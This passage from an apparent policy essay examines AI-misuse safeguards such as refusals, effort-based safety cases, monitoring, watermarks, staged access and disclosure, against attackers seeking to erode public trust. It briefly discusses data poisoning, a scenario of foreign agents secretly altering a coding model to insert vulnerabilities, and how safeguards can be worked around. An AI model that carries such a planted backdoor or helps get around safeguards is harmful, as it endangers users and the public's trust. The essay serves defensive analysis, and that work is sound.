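where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from each success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of succeeding after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how many people are willing to spend that long. The company calculates *R* with the safeguarded model and subtracts the harm it would expect if the model didn't exist.

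Suppose ten people a year make an attempt. Five work for 200 hours, which gives each a 2% chance of success with an unprotected model, and five work for 1,000 hours, which gives each a 10% chance. The expected number of successes is 0.6 per year. If working around the safeguards takes so long that the chances fall to 0.5% and 4%, the expected number drops to about 0.2. If the expected number without the model is 0.1, the safeguards have reduced the model's contribution from 0.5 to about 0.1.

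Safeguards that slow attackers down work well against long projects, such as building a weapon. If they add half an hour to each harmful request, a project that needs 200 requests takes 100 extra hours. But someone who needs only one embarrassing answer to show reporters is delayed by half an hour.

The formula also leaves out harm from failed attempts. Suppose safeguards reduce an attack's chance of success from 20% to 2%. If only successes do harm, the expected harm falls by 90%. But if half of the failures become public, and each of those damages trust as much as a success would, the expected harm per attempt falls by only 15%, from 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60 to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, where 1 is the harm from one success. If a public failure does a tenth as much harm as a success, the fall is 71%. A company that adds this term can see whether, besides stopping attacks, it has to limit the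 damage from news about them.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They say such a case is hard to justify when a few requests can do significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. In one of their simulations, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level after someone discovers a general way around the safeguards. That is enough time for a company that can respond within one month, but an attacker who targets election night may need only a few hours.

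Two smaller steps in their argument depend on motive. They dismiss data poisoning, the planting of harmful material in a model's training data, because nobody who might do it would plausibly want to help novices develop pathogens. They also consider it unlikely that any outsider has both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. Both judgments are reasonable for pathogens. But an attacker might want to poison the data or remove the safeguards to embarrass the company, so a developer shouldn't copy these steps into a safety case about trust.

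Defenders of this approach can reply, probably correctly, that effort stops most people, whatever they want. Someone who is bored or angry may give up at the first identity check, and even a determined attacker has limited time and money. Threat reports don't show how many people gave up, because they describe the ones who didn't. But these barriers are least effective against attacks that need little from the model and against organizations that can pay people to persist. OpenAI estimated that the Chinese operation involved at least hundreds of staff. Developers should keep these barriers, but in a safety case they should claim only that the barriers reduce the number and size of attacks, not that they deter everyone.

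### Monitoring that measures reach

Companies often judge an influence operation by how far it spreads. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use the six categories in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. Category Four operations reach mainstream media, and Category Five operations have help from celebrities or politicians. An operation reaches Category Six if it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or if it includes a call for violence.

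Investigators can apply the scale immediately, using evidence that others can check, and it helps them avoid raising the alarm about posts that nobody read. But *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works less well for operations that don't need a large audience, and proposes also considering private conversations with AI models and how well fake members blend into real communities.

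Some operations aim at a very small audience. OpenAI banned an account, probably from Russia, whose user wrote an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user said the aim was to antagonize President Trump's team. An article like this could succeed with a few dozen readers if they were the right ones. The whole operation had little impact on social media, but OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category Four because African news sites had published some of its articles.

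Category Six also depends partly on how the target responds. If a government responds to an obscure campaign with an emergency law, it can move the campaign from the bottom of the scale to the top. This is reasonable for a measure of impact, since the law is a real effect, but it also lets a provocateur get the top score when officials overreact. Monitoring teams should therefore record whose reaction an operation seems meant to provoke. They would need surveys to find out whether anyone's trust changed.

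Scores for individual users raise a similar problem. Guru and colleagues analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the threat the person poses, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Suppose someone scores 8 out of 10 for threat, 6 for the model's contribution, and 0 for impact because no victim has appeared. Multiplying gives 0, but adding gives 14 out of 30, so an analyst would still notice the case.

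Adding is better for spotting an attacker whose attack doesn't have to work. But the clearest sign of a high-risk user in this data was using the model to move through a network after breaking in. The 54 people who did this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Someone who only wants to claim they broke in doesn't need to do this, and would probably score low. The system ranks cyber operations, as its designers intended, so a company would need a separate measure for attacks on trust.

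### Watermarks and provenance labels

A watermark is a signal hidden in an image, text or recording, usually to show that an AI model produced it. Provenance data is a record of where content came from and how people have edited it, sometimes with a digital signature that reveals tampering. EU law now requires companies that provide AI systems to add machine-readable marks to much AI-generated content, and requires those who use the systems to label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. The rules took effect on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains these rules, but following the code is voluntary.

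These measures are most useful against someone who needs people to believe a fake. If viewers learn that a video of a candidate came from an AI model, the video becomes much less persuasive. The label does less to stop an attacker who wants people to doubt everything, and it may even help that attacker when viewers see "AI-generated" on one video after another.

Germani and Spitale (2026) also warn in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* that someone could forge an AI watermark on a real recording to discredit it, and that people may wrongly trust content that has no mark. Suppose 80 AI-generated videos about an election carry a watermark. If an attacker forges the mark on 20 genuine videos, one in five marked videos is real. Any politician who appears in a damaging marked video can then correctly say that the marks are unreliable.

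Viewers can't tell from a label whether the content is true, either. A charity might use AI to make an accurate video about voting hours, and a propagandist might post a real video of a riot with the wrong date. According to NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), information about origins may help make content trustworthy but doesn't guarantee trustworthiness, "and in some cases may undermine it". NIST also says no technique is a complete solution. Germani and Spitale agree that watermarks can help platforms find large volumes of automated content, which is useful whatever the attacker wants.

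A promising repair is to focus on authenticating genuine content. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that provenance can raise confidence in verified material even when nobody can label every fake, and suggests starting with official announcements, election information and widely read news. An election office could sign every result it publishes so newsrooms could quickly reject forgeries.

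A signature proves only who published a statement. Iran's central bank could have signed its false claim that services were normal, and people would still have been right to disbelieve it. Signing also creates a weakness. If an office signs everything for a year and then forgets once, an attacker can call the unsigned statement a fake. The office therefore needs a second way to confirm what it has published, such as a phone line for reporters.

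### Staged access and incident disclosure

With staged access, a company gives a powerful model to a limited group first and may never release it widely. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic studies the cyber capabilities of its strongest model before wider release. A separate program lets verified security workers use Anthropic's models for tasks that could also help attackers. Guru and colleagues present both as ways to let defenders prepare or keep working.

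The delay helps against anyone who needs the capability, whether they want money, a specific result or publicity. But it doesn't stop an attacker from falsely claiming to have the model. Secrecy makes such a claim harder to disprove, as the rumors about Bitcoin's cryptography showed. People who can't get access may also suspect favoritism, sometimes with good reason. A company can respond to both problems by publishing its criteria for access and having outsiders describe in general terms what the model can do.

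Incident disclosure means telling the public about failures and misuse. Anthropic says it publishes threat reports to help other developers recognize similar activity and to inform governments and civil society. Exposure also usually damages covert propaganda, which depends on readers not knowing who wrote it. But an attacker who wants people to believe that AI systems are out of control may want to appear in such a report.

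This is a weak argument for secrecy, because an AI company that covers up an incident runs the same risk as a bank that hides an intrusion. Users also need to know when a tool they rely on has failed. Companies should disclose incidents that affect users or reveal a real weakness, and withhold only the details that would help someone repeat them. They could regularly publish a total of minor failed attempts, which would keep the record complete without giving each attacker publicity.

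A good disclosure includes the size of the incident and what remains uncertain. In the Malaysian case, the operators' own dashboard showed millions of likes and views for a senior official's account, but Anthropic warned that it couldn't verify these figures. People who sell influence have an obvious reason to exaggerate. Repeating the figures without the warning would have advertised their product and encouraged the belief that fake accounts control elections, which is what a perception hacker wants.

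### Safeguards that work whatever the motive

If a model can't do something dangerous, or nobody outside the company can use it, the attacker's reasons don't matter. Zhang's example is Anthropic's decision in early 2026 not to release its Mythos model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns. Withholding matters most when a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can't monitor what they do, update its filters or withdraw access.

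Securing the weights against theft also doesn't depend on the thief's motive. The research organization RAND classifies possible thieves by capacity, from amateurs to the most capable states. One of its five levels, as Zhang describes it, is a skilled individual with a few weeks and up to $10,000. A company that can keep this person out doesn't need to know whether they would sell the weights, use them or post them online to humiliate the company.

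An AI developer can restrict a model's advanced hacking skills, but removing a widely useful ability, such as writing a convincing letter, would make the model useless for ordinary work. Most attacks on trust need only ordinary abilities like this. Against these attacks, measures outside the model, such as paper ballots and deposit insurance, may protect people better than anything the developer can do.

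| Safeguard | Assumes a wish for profit? | Assumes a need for a specific result? | If the attacker accepts or wants exposure | Repair or supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | No | Yes, something recognizably dangerous | Still block dangerous material, but miss ordinary-looking text | Rules about deception; linking related requests |
| Prices and usage limits | Yes, if they are meant to deter | No | Reduce the volume, but deter less | Treat them as a cap on volume |
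| Identity checks and bans | Partly, since losing an account must hurt | No | Slow the attacker down; a ban may bring publicity | Detection based on behavior; reasons and appeals |
| Safety cases based on effort | No | Yes, a working attack that takes many requests | Understate harm from quick attacks and public failures | Add a term for failures; assess quick attacks separately |
| Monitoring based on reach | No | Yes, a large audience | Misses small audiences; an overreaction raises the score | Record the intended audience; survey trust |
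| Watermarks and labels | No | Yes, a fake that people believe | May add to general doubt | Sign official content; provide a second way to check it |
| Staged access | No | No, if the attacker needs the capability | Still delays use, but can't stop false claims of access | Published criteria; outside testing |
| Incident disclosure | No | Partly, an operation that must stay secret | May provide publicity | State the scale and uncertainty |
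| Withholding a capability | No | No, if the attacker needs the capability | Still works | Evidence to answer false claims |
| Securing model weights | No | No, if the attacker needs the weights | Still works | Evidence to answer false claims |

### When the AI company is the target

AI developers also depend on trust. Most users can't check whether a model is safe, so they rely on the company that made it and the evaluators who tested it. An attacker can try to damage that trust without using the model, for example by faking a harmful answer or claiming to have tampered with the model.

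Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider attackers who secretly change AI systems. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They don't count profit-seeking criminals among the main suspects because stealing data or demanding ransoms pays better. They also list what each kind of attacker would lose if caught, such as good diplomatic relations or personal freedom. For attackers who want to spread distrust, the list should also include what they would gain from being caught.

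Their opening scenario shows how large that gain could be. In 2028, foreign agents secretly alter a coding model so that it adds weaknesses to American software. When researchers find out nine months later, companies and the government have to rewrite years of work because they can't tell the safe code from the rest. The agents wanted access to American systems, and the crisis of confidence was a by-product. But an attacker could aim for the crisis itself. A false claim of tampering might cause part of that crisis if nobody could quickly disprove it.

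Banerjee and Aarne expect sabotage to be fairly easy to detect, because developers would notice a drop in performance. An attacker who wants the public to know that a model is unreliable may not mind being detected. Detection is still valuable, since it lets the developer repair the model and show that the repair worked. Tamper-proof logs and signed copies of the weights could also help a developer show that a model was never altered.

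However, the company may be wrong about who is an attacker, or may find it convenient to call an honest researcher one. If a user publishes a harmful answer that the model really gave, the company should fix the fault whatever the user's motive. Someone outside the company should judge disputed claims, just as an election office shouldn't decide alone which of its critics are sincere.

Evaluators face similar accusations, for example that a company saw the test questions in advance or that a bad result was withheld. Both could happen, so evaluators need a way to show that they didn't. Zhang proposes that evaluators write down which attackers they have in mind before they run a test, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. If they also published the plan's date and the results of every planned test, outsiders could more easily check whether anyone had changed the test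 afterward.

An overreaction can do more damage than the original incident. Suppose a model receives a million questions about an election each day, and 100 of them come from attackers. A filter that blocks 90% of the attackers' questions and 1% of the others would stop 90 attackers' questions and about 10,000 honest ones. If a hoax provokes the company into blocking every election question, nearly a million honest questions go unanswered each day, and voters may turn to worse sources.

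### Comparing the repairs

Linking small acts across accounts has the best evidence so far. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) evaluates a defense that tracks each user's activity across several sessions. The defense requires a stable way to identify users, so the paper suggests making throwaway accounts harder to create. Companies already connect accounts. Anthropic became suspicious of about 70 fake news sites when they published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, and it traced the network to a single account.

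These successes show that companies can find coordinated activity, but not how much they miss or whether finding it protects public trust. Linking also requires companies to keep more information about their users, and it may make a union whose members all ask for help with similar letters look like an attacker. A person should therefore review a match before the company bans anyone. Companies can improve their chances of finding coordinated activity by sharing leads, as Meta did when it alerted OpenAI to the Russian account behind the Nobel Prize article.

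Independent verification would help most when an attacker claims that a system has failed. An outside group could examine the evidence and say whether the failure was real, how serious it was and whether the company had fixed it. The US center that Banerjee and Aarne recommend, where AI developers and security agencies would share information about threats, could support this work. But a center that belongs to the government and the companies might not convince people who distrust both, so the verifiers would need independent funding and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings. They would also have to work quickly, since a report published a month after an election would be too late to reassure people on election night. Nobody seems to have tested whether an independent verdict restores confidence after a claimed AI failure.

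Disclosing an operation's scale and any uncertainty about it takes less effort, and companies already do this. In their threat reports, OpenAI and Anthropic usually state how many people an operation reached and what their investigators couldn't confirm. The evidence that this helps readers is indirect, and the experiments on misinformation warnings found few clear differences between versions of the same message.

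Of the four repairs, rehearsal has the least certain effect on trust, although many organizations already use it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practice responding to new risks before they release a model. A drill for this attacker should include a false claim, a real failure and a claim that nobody can yet confirm or rule out. Staff should agree beforehand on the smallest restriction that would deal with each case, who can approve a larger one and when it will expire. Existing exercises rarely measure public belief, so they can't show whether a proportionate response preserves trust.

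A developer with limited money should probably begin by linking accounts and improving its disclosures, since it can do both with information it already has. It could also test its disclosures before it needs them. Researchers could show people, at random, one of two notices about the same fictional incident, only one of which includes the scale and uncertainty, and then ask them to judge whether statements about the model are true or false. As in the election exercise, one version should include a serious fault.
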